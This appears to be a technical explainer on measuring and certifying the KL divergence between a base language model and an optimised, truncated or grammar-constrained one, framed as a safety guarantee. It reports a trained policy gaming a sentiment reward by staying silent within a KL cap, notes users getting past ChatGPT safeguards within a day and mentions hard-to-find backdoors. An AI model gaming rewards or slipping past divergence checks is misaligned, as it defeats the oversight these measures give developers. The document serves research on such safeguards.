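# Measuring and certifying how far an AI system's outputs have moved from a base distribution

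## Divergence from a base distribution and what is needed to compute it

Given a request, a language model or image generator assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random. Developers usually begin with a model that imitates existing text or images, then change its output probabilities by training it further to earn a reward, drawing many outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, or adding a planning procedure. A divergence is a statistical measure of how far the new distribution is from the original, and several proposals for safe AI depend on keeping it small.

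Q is the base distribution, the trusted reference over outputs, such as a language model before optimisation. P is the selected distribution that results from training, search, selection or planning. If a program can compute the probability of any output under both, finding the divergence is mostly a matter of averaging. Often these probabilities are unavailable. A company may sell outputs without disclosing their probabilities. An image generator may build pictures through a process too indirect for anyone to compute a picture's probability. A customer may also be unable to tell whether the model that answered was the one the company named.

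### Definitions and a worked example

For a single output x, the log density ratio is log P(x)/Q(x). It is zero if x is equally likely under both distributions, positive if selection has made x more common, and negative if selection has made it rarer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of this ratio over outputs drawn from P:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all outputs x.

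The max-divergence is the largest log density ratio over all outputs. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) treat KL divergence and max-divergence as members of one family, indexed by a number called the order. KL has order 1 and max-divergence has order infinity. They prove that the divergence never falls as the order rises, so KL never exceeds max-divergence. Divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

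Suppose Q gives each of 8 outputs a probability of 1/8, and P always returns the same one of them. That output's probability rises from 1/8 to 1, a ratio of 8. The other seven never occur under P, so they add nothing to the average. KL(P||Q) is therefore log 8, which is 3 bits or 2.08 nats, and the max-divergence is the same. The two agree because P is Q restricted to a set A of outputs, and in that case the Rényi divergence is −ln Q(A) at every order, as van Erven and Harremoës note in their first example. If P kept two of the eight outputs instead, the divergence would be log 4, or 2 bits.

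Max-divergence and KL divergence usually differ, sometimes by a lot. For example, a base distribution might produce some dangerous output once in a million draws, while a selected distribution produces it once in a thousand and otherwise follows the base. The max-divergence is then ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because it averages the log ratio over draws from the selected distribution, and the large ratio occurs in only one draw in a thousand.

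### Why the number is wanted

Selection by a score goes wrong when the score omits something that matters. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), presents the quantilizer as a safer design. A quantilizer ranks the base's outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates her guarantee that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under Q, so an overlooked harm that averages at most k under Q averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. The max-divergence from Q is therefore at most log 1/q. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call more broadly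 for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and they warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can stop matching real harm once a system optimises against it. Their definition of such systems does not mention divergence, but bounding divergence would limit how far a system can optimise against the stand-in.

KL(P||Q) is also used in everyday model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the original model is then trained to raise its predicted score. Developers add a penalty on KL(P||Q) to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the approach behind all the leading language models of the time.

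### Why the direction matters

KL(P||Q) and KL(Q||P) are different quantities. Suppose that in one draw out of ten, the deployed system P produces an output that the base Q never produces, and that P otherwise follows Q. Then KL(P||Q) is infinite, but KL(Q||P) is −ln 0.9, about 0.1 nats, because it averages over Q's outputs, which never include the new one. For safety, the average has to be over the outputs the deployed system will actually produce, so the measure should be KL(P||Q). Cohen and colleagues make the same point about catastrophes, showing that an outcome that is impossible under the base is also impossible under any policy with finite KL(P||Q).

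Some familiar distances lack this property, including total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Moving one per cent of the probability onto a catastrophe that the base would never cause gives a distance of only 0.01. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its score. If the score is flawed, those may be the actions a designer fears, and even a perfectly trustworthy base does not prevent this.

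The direction of KL divergence needed for safety can be the harder one to compute. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains an agent on recorded demonstrations by an expert whose action probabilities are unavailable. KL(agent||expert) therefore cannot be calculated, so the paper uses KL(expert||agent), evaluated on the demonstrations. The demonstrations determine even this quantity only up to a constant set by the expert's entropy. The constant does not depend on the agent, so it does not affect how agents rank, but it matters to anyone who needs the distance itself.

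KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to Q and still be far from the policy that Q imitates. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two outcomes. The trusted policy never takes a certain action, the base imitates it but takes that action with some tiny probability, and the optimised policy equals the base. KL(optimised||base) is then zero and KL(trusted||base) can be made arbitrarily small, yet KL(optimised||trusted) is infinite. Training a model to imitate people typically makes KL(people||model) small, which is the same direction as KL(trusted||base) and so does not rule out this problem. A small KL(P||Q) therefore shows that P is close to Q, but not that Q deserves trust.

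### Two rules for working with divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it has a next-token distribution, which is its probabilities for the next token given the text so far. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models over a whole text equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between their next-token distributions, where the expectation runs over texts drawn from P. This holds even when the steps depend on one another. For max-divergence, when the steps depend on one another, the total is at most the sum of the largest log ratios possible at each step.

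Small divergences per token therefore add up. At 0.05 nats per token, a 500-token answer is 25 nats from the base. Cohen and colleagues observed a stronger effect with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped the KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token transcript. Under the 20-nat cap, which is less than 0.08 nats per token, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, since a base model that has already seen several silent turns predicts more silence. When the researchers lengthened the chat and kept the same total cap, the departure from the base either stayed about the same or grew more dramatic.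 They advise developers to think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token, and the chain rule makes it possible to compute that total.

Their silent teacher also illustrates the problem with Q. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real training conversations contained a teacher who kept responding to a troubled student with silence. They concluded that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the human data, although it was within 10 nats of the model of that data.

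By the data-processing inequality, summarising the outputs of two distributions with the same procedure, random or not, cannot increase the divergence between them. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this at every order. In the earlier example of eight equally likely outputs, a system that always returns output 3 diverges from the base by 3 bits. An observer who learns only whether the output's number is odd or even always sees "odd", which has probability 1/2 under the base, and so measures only 1 bit. The divergence between summaries is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between outputs. The divergence between complete records of how the outputs came about is an upper bound, because each output is itself a summary of its record.

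The inequality also shows how much a divergence limit constrains a particular harm. Suppose the base distribution produces a harmful output once in a million draws. A max-divergence limit of 10 nats caps the selected distribution's rate of harm at about 2.2 per cent, which is the base rate times e^10 (about 22,026). A KL limit of 10 nats is much looser. It allows a rate of up to about 76 per cent, the largest harmful probability that keeps the KL divergence over the two categories, harmful and harmless, within 10 nats. Anyone who states a budget in nats therefore has to say which divergence it limits.

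### What the measuring party can see

With full probabilities, one can evaluate P(x) and Q(x) for any output x. Cohen and colleagues could do this because they held both the Mixtral base model and the policy they had trained from it. They built the policy so that its KL divergence from the base could not exceed a budget supplied as an input. An ordinary penalty had failed because the reward outweighed it once training found a strategy with a high enough reward. Even with full access, the expected value over whole texts has to be estimated by sampling, because there are too many possible texts to sum over.

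Commercial interfaces often expose only some probabilities. For some models, OpenAI's has returned the log-probabilities of up to twenty of the most likely tokens at each position. An outsider can group all the other tokens into one category, do the same for a known base distribution, and compare the two. By the data-processing inequality, the result is a lower bound on the divergence at that step.

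Carey's experiments had only samples from the base distribution. His quantilizer for the game Video Pinball learned from 380 recorded games by human players. These samples gave no way to compute how probable some other way of playing would have been. He names this limitation as one of two reasons why the theoretical guarantee might fail in practice.

Carey's second reason concerns another kind of access, knowledge of the selection rule. In a simulated hopping task, he kept the top 1 per cent of demonstrations by score. This rule caps the max-divergence at ln 100, or 4.6 nats, without anyone having to compute the probability of an output. But he then trained a neural network to imitate the selected demonstrations. The network only approximates the rule, so the cap is not guaranteed to hold for the network. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base and returns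 the one with the highest score.

A generation trace is the set of intermediate random choices that produced an output. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. When the sampler adds fresh randomness at each step, each step's probability is easy to compute, but the final image's probability requires summing over every path that could have led to it. Similarly, when a language model reasons before answering, the probability of its visible answer requires summing over all the hidden reasoning that could have led to it.

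Finally, the verifier may need the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, accepts a seed with each request. If the provider (who generates the output) and the verifier (who checks a claim about it) both have the seed and the model's weights, the verifier can in principle replay the sampling and compare results. A replay gives evidence about which procedure produced the output, but does not by itself give a value for the divergence.

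### Four kinds of claim

An estimate is meant to be close to the true divergence, but it isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. In the earlier example, selection raised the probability of a dangerous output from one in a million to one in a thousand. Someone who draws 100 outputs from P and averages the log density ratios will miss that output about nine times in ten. The average will then be −0.001 nats, even if the calculation has no mistakes. The true value is 0.006, and KL divergence is never negative.

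A high-confidence bound lies above, or below, the true value with a stated probability. An example from Dalrymple and colleagues, about failure rate rather than divergence, shows why that probability should be stated. They say that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. At exactly that rate, a million miles without an intervention would still happen about 37 per cent of the time. The record therefore supports the claim with roughly 63 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. These figures assume that road conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

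A test that failed to find a difference is weaker evidence still, though people often report it as if it were a bound. It shows only that one procedure, with a given number of samples, did not detect a gap. We learn little from this unless we also know how large a gap the procedure would have detected. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. They also cite work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a developer can make cryptographically hard to find without the trigger.

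A certificate is evidence from which a third party can verify a stated upper bound or a stated sampling procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of verifying an AI system from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests are at level 1. Sound bounds, where the true probability of failure is at most the established value, begin at level 9, and in their view strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. People can rely on a proof without understanding how it was found, since a checker can be a few hundred lines of code. A provider may compute a valid high-confidence bound from its private logs, but a verifier who cannot inspect the logs, or cannot confirm that they came from the deployed model, has to trust the provider, so the bound is not a certificate.

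## Monte Carlo estimates when both probabilities can be computed

Suppose one party holds both models, as Cohen and colleagues did with Mixtral, and can read each model's next-token distribution after any text. It can then compute P(x) and Q(x) for any output x by multiplying the probabilities of x's tokens, including the probability that the text ends where it does. The exact sum over all texts is still infeasible to compute. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 10^47 texts of exactly ten tokens. With no limit on length, the set is infinite, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Efficient exact algorithms exist for some much simpler text generators, but nobody expects one for neural language models, so people estimate the sum by sampling.

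### Averaging the log ratio

The plain Monte Carlo estimate takes M outputs drawn from P, scores each one under both models, and averages the log density ratios:

estimate = (1/M) Σ log (P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the M sampled outputs.

The Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true KL(P||Q). Its variance is Var[log(P(x)/Q(x))]/M, where M is the number of sampled outputs, so quadrupling M halves the standard deviation.

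The estimate can be negative because a small sample may contain mostly outputs that P produces less often than Q. This happened in the earlier example, where 100 draws missed a rare dangerous output. The problem is worst when the two distributions are close. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) takes two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose means differ by 0.1. The true KL is 0.005 nats, and the log ratio of a single draw has a standard deviation 20 times as large. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to a tenth of the true KL would take 40,000 draws.

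### Schulman's non-negative estimator

Let r = Q(x)/P(x), so that the plain estimate from one output is −log r. Averaged over outputs drawn from P, r equals Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1. So r − 1 averages zero, and adding it to the plain estimate changes the noise without changing the average. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate. It helps here because −log r falls as r − 1 rises, so the errors in the two terms tend to offset each other. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of the two terms is −KL(P||Q) − KL(Q||P), which is never positive.

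Schulman's estimator is the sum of the two parts, averaged over the sampled outputs:

(r − 1) − log r.

Since log r never exceeds r − 1, no output contributes a negative amount. For the bell curves, the standard deviation of a single draw falls from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times, so about 200 draws now give the same precision as 40,000 did before.

Schulman's estimator loses its advantage as the distributions move apart, and eventually has a higher variance than the plain one. From the covariance above, its variance is lower only if Var[r] is less than 2(KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P)). Var[r] equals Σ Q(x)²/P(x) − 1, which has no upper limit. If Q produces some output one time in ten and P produces it one time in a million, that output adds 10,000 to Var[r] but only about 0.0001 to the variance of the plain estimate. For normal distributions one standard deviation apart, Schulman finds a small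 advantage, with a standard deviation of 1.7 times the true KL against 2 times for the plain estimate. At three standard deviations apart, where the true KL is 4.5 nats, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 3 for the plain estimate and about 90 for Schulman's. The r − 1 term can be weighted by the factor that minimises the variance instead of by 1, but that factor depends on P and Q and usually has to be estimated from a pilot sample.

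The estimator is also unbiased only if P can produce everything that Q can. Otherwise r averages less than 1 and the estimate is too low. The samples must come from the model being measured. According to PyTorch's manual page for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that applies Schulman's formula token by token, tokens from any other source still give a non-negative number, but it no longer estimates either KL divergence.

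Schulman had earlier used a simpler formula, ½(log r)². Let u be the log density ratio, so that r = e^(−u), which is about 1 − u + u²/2 when u is small. Because r averages exactly 1, the average of u, which is the KL divergence, must be about half the average of u². The formula is therefore nearly right when P and Q are close. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes it as a biased estimate with smaller errors for close distributions. In Schulman's tests it was 0.2 per cent too high at a true KL of 0.005 and 25 per cent too high at 0.5.

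### Replacing sampled tokens with exact divergences

The plain estimate adds up one log ratio per token, and each of those ratios depends on which token the model happened to draw. Much of this noise is avoidable, because anyone with both next-token distributions can average over all the tokens that the model might have drawn at that point. Replacing a random quantity with its average given what came before is known as Rao-Blackwellization, and Amini and colleagues apply it at every position:

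1. Draw an output from P, as before.
2. At each position, take the text so far and read off the full next-token distributions of P and Q.
3. Compute the exact KL divergence between those two distributions by summing over the vocabulary, with "end of text" as one of the options.
4. Add up these divergences along the output, and average the totals over the M outputs.

By the chain rule, the expected value of this estimate is KL(P||Q) over whole texts. The estimate cannot be negative, since every term is a KL divergence. The remaining randomness comes from which texts were sampled.

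The Rao-Blackwellized estimate needs more access than the other two, which use only the probability of each sampled token, or 500 numbers per model for a 500-token answer. It uses the whole distribution at each position, about 25 million numbers per model with GPT-2's vocabulary. A commercial interface that returns only the twenty most likely tokens does not supply these. For someone who runs both models, the extra arithmetic is minor because each model already computes its full distribution at every step.

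### A two-token example

Suppose every output consists of two tokens, each either A or B. Under the base Q, A and B each have probability 1/2 at both positions. Under P, the first token is A with probability 3/4. After an A, the second token is also A with probability 3/4, and after a B, A and B each have probability 1/2.

The output AA has probability 9/16 under P and 1/4 under Q, so the plain estimate is ln(9/4), or 0.811 nats. Schulman's estimator adds r − 1, where r is 4/9, which gives 0.255. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator sums the exact divergences at the two tokens. Each is ¾ ln 1.5 + ¼ ln 0.5, or 0.131, so the estimate is 0.262. The estimates for the other outputs are computed the same way.

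| Output | P | Q | Plain | Schulman | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 9/16 | 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.255 | 0.262 |
| AB | 3/16 | 1/4 | −0.288 | 0.046 | 0.262 |
| BA | 1/8 | 1/4 | −0.693 | 0.307 | 0.131 |
| BB | 1/8 | 1/4 | −0.693 | 0.307 | 0.131 |
| Average under P | | | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.673 | 0.091 | 0.057 |

All three average to the true divergence, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is the steadiest.

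In another case, the base Q produces AA and BA with probability 1/4 each and BB with probability 1/2. P is the base with BB filtered out, so it produces AA and BA with probability 1/2 each. The true divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The plain estimate is 0.693 on every draw. Schulman's estimate is wrong, at 0.193 on every draw, because P never produces BB, which has half of Q's probability, and r is always 1/2. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.144 if the first token is A and 1.242 if it is B, which averages to 0.693 but has a standard deviation of 0.55.

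This second case is a counterexample to Amini and colleagues' theorem that their estimator's variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. The Rao-Blackwell argument guarantees this for each token's term alone, but not for the sum, because log ratios at different positions can cancel. Here the first token's log ratio is 0.693 for A and −0.405 for B, the second token's is 0 after A and 1.099 after B, and both pairs add up to 0.693. Averaging out the first token's ratio removes this cancellation. The plain estimate can therefore be the better choice for a system that filters a base model.

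### The GPT-2 experiment

Ordinary fine-tuning looks more like the first case. Amini and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model trained on IMDB film reviews and fine-tuned it to write positive reviews. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred, and they marked the pairs with a sentiment classifier. For prompts, they used the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 held-out reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations of each prompt from the fine-tuned model and computed every estimator repeatedly with 1, 5 or 10 outputs per prompt.

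| Estimator | 1 output per prompt | 5 outputs | 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after the ± are small because they are standard deviations of the average over all 512 prompts. A standard deviation of 0.16 for that average implies roughly 3.6 for one output to one prompt. Going from 0.16 to 0.11 cuts the variance by about half, so the Rao-Blackwellized estimate reaches the same precision with about half as many outputs. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the two-hundredfold one in Schulman's bell-curve example.

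Schulman's estimator did badly, as the bell-curve calculation would predict for a divergence this large. Its 0.48 shortfall means that r averaged about 0.52 over the samples instead of the theoretical 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Failing to sample the outputs with the largest r would also lower the average, and those outputs are negative reviews, which the base often wrote and the fine-tuned model almost never writes. The instability varied by prompt and was worst for neutral and negative ones.

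The choice of estimator also affected training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a KL penalty based on the plain estimate and 18 with one based on the Rao-Blackwellized estimate. Of the models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL, 76 per cent used the Rao-Blackwellized estimate.

The KL that training software reports can differ from KL(P||Q), because the software often saves time by training on outputs from a slightly older version of the model. Amini and colleagues examined the estimate that open-source libraries use with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They showed that on average it equals KL(P||Q) minus the divergence between the current model and the older version, so it is too low by the amount the model has moved since it generated the outputs. An estimate from fresh outputs of the final model is better evidence of closeness to the base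 than a training log.

### Per token, per output and per prompt

All the estimators above estimate KL per output, the expected log ratio for a complete answer to a given prompt. This limits how much more likely a harmful answer can become. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, also computes it by summing the token log ratios, and adds that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

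KL per token can be calculated in two ways. Suppose one sampled answer has 10 tokens, another has 990, and each has a log ratio of 5 nats. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.01 nats per token. Computing a rate for each answer and averaging them gives about 0.25. A reported per-token figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it and how long the answers were.

Developers usually average again over a set of prompts, as in the 6.76 above. This average describes a user whose prompt comes at random from that set. Over 512 prompts, an average of 0.1 nats could mean 51 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest, so the average gives no guarantee for a user who searches for that prompt.

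### How large the numbers usually are

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares many pairs of public models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection. It reports the divergence in bits per byte of text because different models split text into tokens differently.

| Comparison | KL, bits per byte |
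|---|---|
| Saved versions 1,000 training steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| The same, early in pretraining | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Same small model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes of one model family | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after storing the weights in 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Before and after storing the weights in 4 bits | 0.49 (median) |
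| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 (median) |

For comparison, they estimate that the passages themselves contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte. The passages average 972 bytes, so the median for fine-tuning is about 270 nats per passage. Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to say nothing under a 20-nat cap that covered 256 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that cap is 0.03 bits per byte, about the difference between neighbouring versions of a model late in its pretraining.

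These figures rest on an approximation from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025). For each text in a fixed set, one takes the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, and half the variance of those differences estimates the KL. This follows from the expansion behind Schulman's squared formula. For close distributions, the KL is about half the average squared log ratio, and the average log ratio is small enough that its square hardly matters. The fixed texts can replace samples from the models if both models are also close to the distribution the texts came from. Neither model then has to generate text, and one pass per model is enough to compare over a thousand models with one another.

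The approximation is better for ranking pairs of models than for measuring the distance between them. The expansion isn't guaranteed to be accurate at a divergence as large as 270 nats. The original tests found correlations of 0.89 and 0.90 with other measures of KL, which support the ranking but not the absolute values, and one of those measures was itself an approximation that tends to overestimate. The variance is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish KL(P||Q), which a safety argument needs, from KL(Q||P). Because the texts are fixed, the estimate may barely reflect behaviour that appears only in a model's own outputs, such as the silent teacher's.

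## How truncation, temperature and output constraints change the divergence

A language model's answers are often not sampled directly from the probabilities it computes. Before drawing each token, the serving program may discard unlikely tokens, sharpen the distribution, or block tokens that would break a required format. Each of these steps moves the deployed system's output distribution away from the model's, even without further training. The divergence may be a fraction of a nat or infinite, depending on which distribution assigns zero probability to tokens that the other allows.

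### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely next tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) treats both as one operation, truncation. The sampler uses the text so far to choose a set of tokens, sets every other token's probability to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the chosen tokens to add up to 1.

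Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, which total 0.95, and divides their probabilities by 0.95. Whenever a distribution is restricted to a set of outputs and renormalized, its KL divergence and max-divergence from the full distribution both equal −log of the total probability kept, which here is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a short proof that no other distribution over the same kept tokens has a smaller KL divergence from the full distribution.

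If a sampling rule keeps tokens with total probability Z and renormalizes them, the KL from the base distribution at that step is −ln Z. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to show that the KL over a whole output is the expected sum of these per-token values. Top-p with p = 0.9 always keeps at least 0.9 of the probability, so it adds at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per token and at most 105 nats over 1,000 tokens. The actual KL is usually lower, since a token with probability 0.99 is kept alone and adds only 0.01 nats. Top-k has no comparable cap. Keeping 50 of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens could add up to 6.9 nats in one step if the distribution were nearly flat.

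A limit of 105 nats is too loose to guarantee safety, because it allows an output to become about 6 × 10^45 times as likely. Over 256 tokens the limit is still 27 nats, and Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to say nothing within 20 nats.

KL(full||truncated) is infinite, because the full model draws the fourth token one time in twenty and the truncated sampler never does.

If both distributions give a token zero probability, software may compute log(0/0) and return "not a number", which makes the whole average undefined. The token should contribute zero, because P never produces it. Code that sums over the full vocabulary at each position, as the Rao-Blackwellized estimator does, has to handle this case explicitly.

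### Infinite divergence by accident

A developer can get an infinite KL(P||Q) by declaring a base model that a host serves with truncation and then sampling the optimised model without it. Default settings make this easy. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) explains that the company takes its defaults from a configuration file published with each model. The file for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. If the file sets no value, the host passes none. A fine-tuned copy saved without the file could therefore be sampled without truncation while the original is truncated.

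Serving programs also differ in how they choose sampling settings. According to Modular's documentation, its program uses the user's values first, then those in the model's file, then its own defaults. In an older vLLM example script, *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, the file's values apply only if the operator asks for them. The same weights and request can therefore produce different distributions, and an outsider may need to replay the sampling to find out which settings were used.

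The divergence can be infinite even if the two models have identical weights. Suppose truncation removes an average of 5 per cent of the served base's probability at each step. In about 99 per cent of 100-token answers, an untruncated copy of the same model would then produce at least one token to which the served base assigns zero probability. A plain Monte Carlo estimate of the divergence would become infinite almost immediately.

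An infinite divergence is harder to notice when the optimised model rarely produces the tokens that truncation makes impossible for the base model. If it produces them once in a million tokens, then 100 answers of 500 tokens will contain none about 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate will be finite and look ordinary. Computing both sides from the models' untruncated probabilities avoids the infinity, but the result then describes two systems that may not be the ones in use. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) notes that researchers similarly tend to report a text generation model's fit to held-out text using its probabilities before truncation.

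### Temperature and greedy decoding

Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards likely tokens, and one above 1 flattens the distribution. No probability becomes zero at any positive temperature, so the KL is finite in both directions. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The KL from the sharpened distribution to the original is 0.057 nats, and the reverse is 0.062.

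As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The KL to the base rises steadily to −log of that token's probability, here ln 2 or 0.69 nats, and the reverse KL becomes infinite. A greedy system gives one fixed answer x to each prompt, so its total divergence is −log Q(x). If each token of a 500-token answer had probability 0.8 under the base, the total would be 112 nats, even though the system always picked the base's most likely token.

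Lowering the temperature can multiply a token's probability by at most 1 divided by the top token's original probability, but raising it has no such limit. If one token has probability one in a million and another has nearly all the rest, temperature 2 raises the rare token to about one in a thousand, the same increase as in the earlier example of a dangerous output.

Temperature and top-p are often used together, as in Llama's defaults. If the program lowers the temperature first, top-p keeps 0.9 of the sharpened distribution, so the divergence from the original model is no longer capped at 0.105 nats per token. It is capped only at its value under greedy decoding, which is −log of the top token's original probability.

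### Requiring a valid format

Programs that pass a model's output to other software often need it to follow a grammar, a set of formal rules such as those for JSON. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser reads the text so far and lists the next tokens that can still lead to a valid text. The sampler then masks all other tokens, setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling those of the listed tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this method.

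One can also condition the whole output on validity, which removes the invalid outputs and keeps the base's relative probabilities among the valid ones. The resulting divergence from the base is −log Q(valid), where Q(valid) is the probability that the base produces a valid output. No system that always produces valid outputs can have a smaller divergence. By the data-processing inequality, such a system's divergence is at least the divergence computed from the valid/invalid label alone, which is −log Q(valid).

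Masking usually increases the divergence more because it ignores how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending. Suppose the base distribution's first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The next token completes a valid output with probability 0.01 after A and probability 1 after B.

| Output | Base | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then valid | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.9 |
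| A, then invalid | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then valid | 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.1 |
| KL from the base, in nats | | 2.22 | 4.14 |
| Max-divergence from the base, in nats | | 2.22 | 4.61 |

Suppose a base model Q starts its output with A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and the only valid continuation has probability 0.01 after A and 1 after B. A valid output then has probability 0.109 under Q, so conditioning Q on validity gives a KL divergence from Q of −ln 0.109, or 2.22 nats. Masking invalid tokens at each step allows both first tokens, so the output still starts with A 90 per cent of the time, and the mask then forces the continuation that had a 1 per cent chance. The log ratio is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, for the output starting with A and zero for the one starting with B, so the divergence is 0.9 × 4.61, about 4.14 nats. If the valid output starting with A were harmful, masking would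 make it 100 times as likely as under Q, and conditioning about 9 times.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed this effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and without constraints it complied about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30 per cent of the outputs ended in 1, because any output that starts with 0 must continue to 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect of the same grammar on a model that gives all the strings equal probability. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should have probability 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

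*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking and conditioning give the same next-token distribution at a given position exactly when every allowed token leaves the same chance of a valid ending. Otherwise, the KL from the masked distribution to the conditioned one is at most the log of the ratio of the highest chance to the lowest. In the example, that ratio is 100, so the KL is at most 4.61 nats, and its actual value is 1.93 nats.

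### Sampling closer to the conditional distribution

The simplest way to condition the base exactly on valid output is to draw complete outputs until one is valid. This takes about nine draws on average in the example, but a strict format can make valid outputs too rare for this to work. Computing the conditioned next-token probabilities directly requires computing the total probability of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical for language models.

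Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimate of the chance that the output's prefixes lead to valid texts. In the two-token example, ASAp needs only one output beginning with A to find that 0.01 of the probability after A is valid. On the next draw it picks A with probability 0.083, the same as under conditioning.

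Real grammars have far more branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks with the open-weight model Mistral-7B. ASAp came closer than masking to the model's own expected values on both kinds of programming task but not on sentence parsing, which had only six tasks. On some tasks its KL barely improved after 2,000 samples. The researchers compared methods by KL from the unconstrained model, which exceeds the KL from the conditioned distribution by −log Q(valid). This constant is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but a safety budget has to include it.

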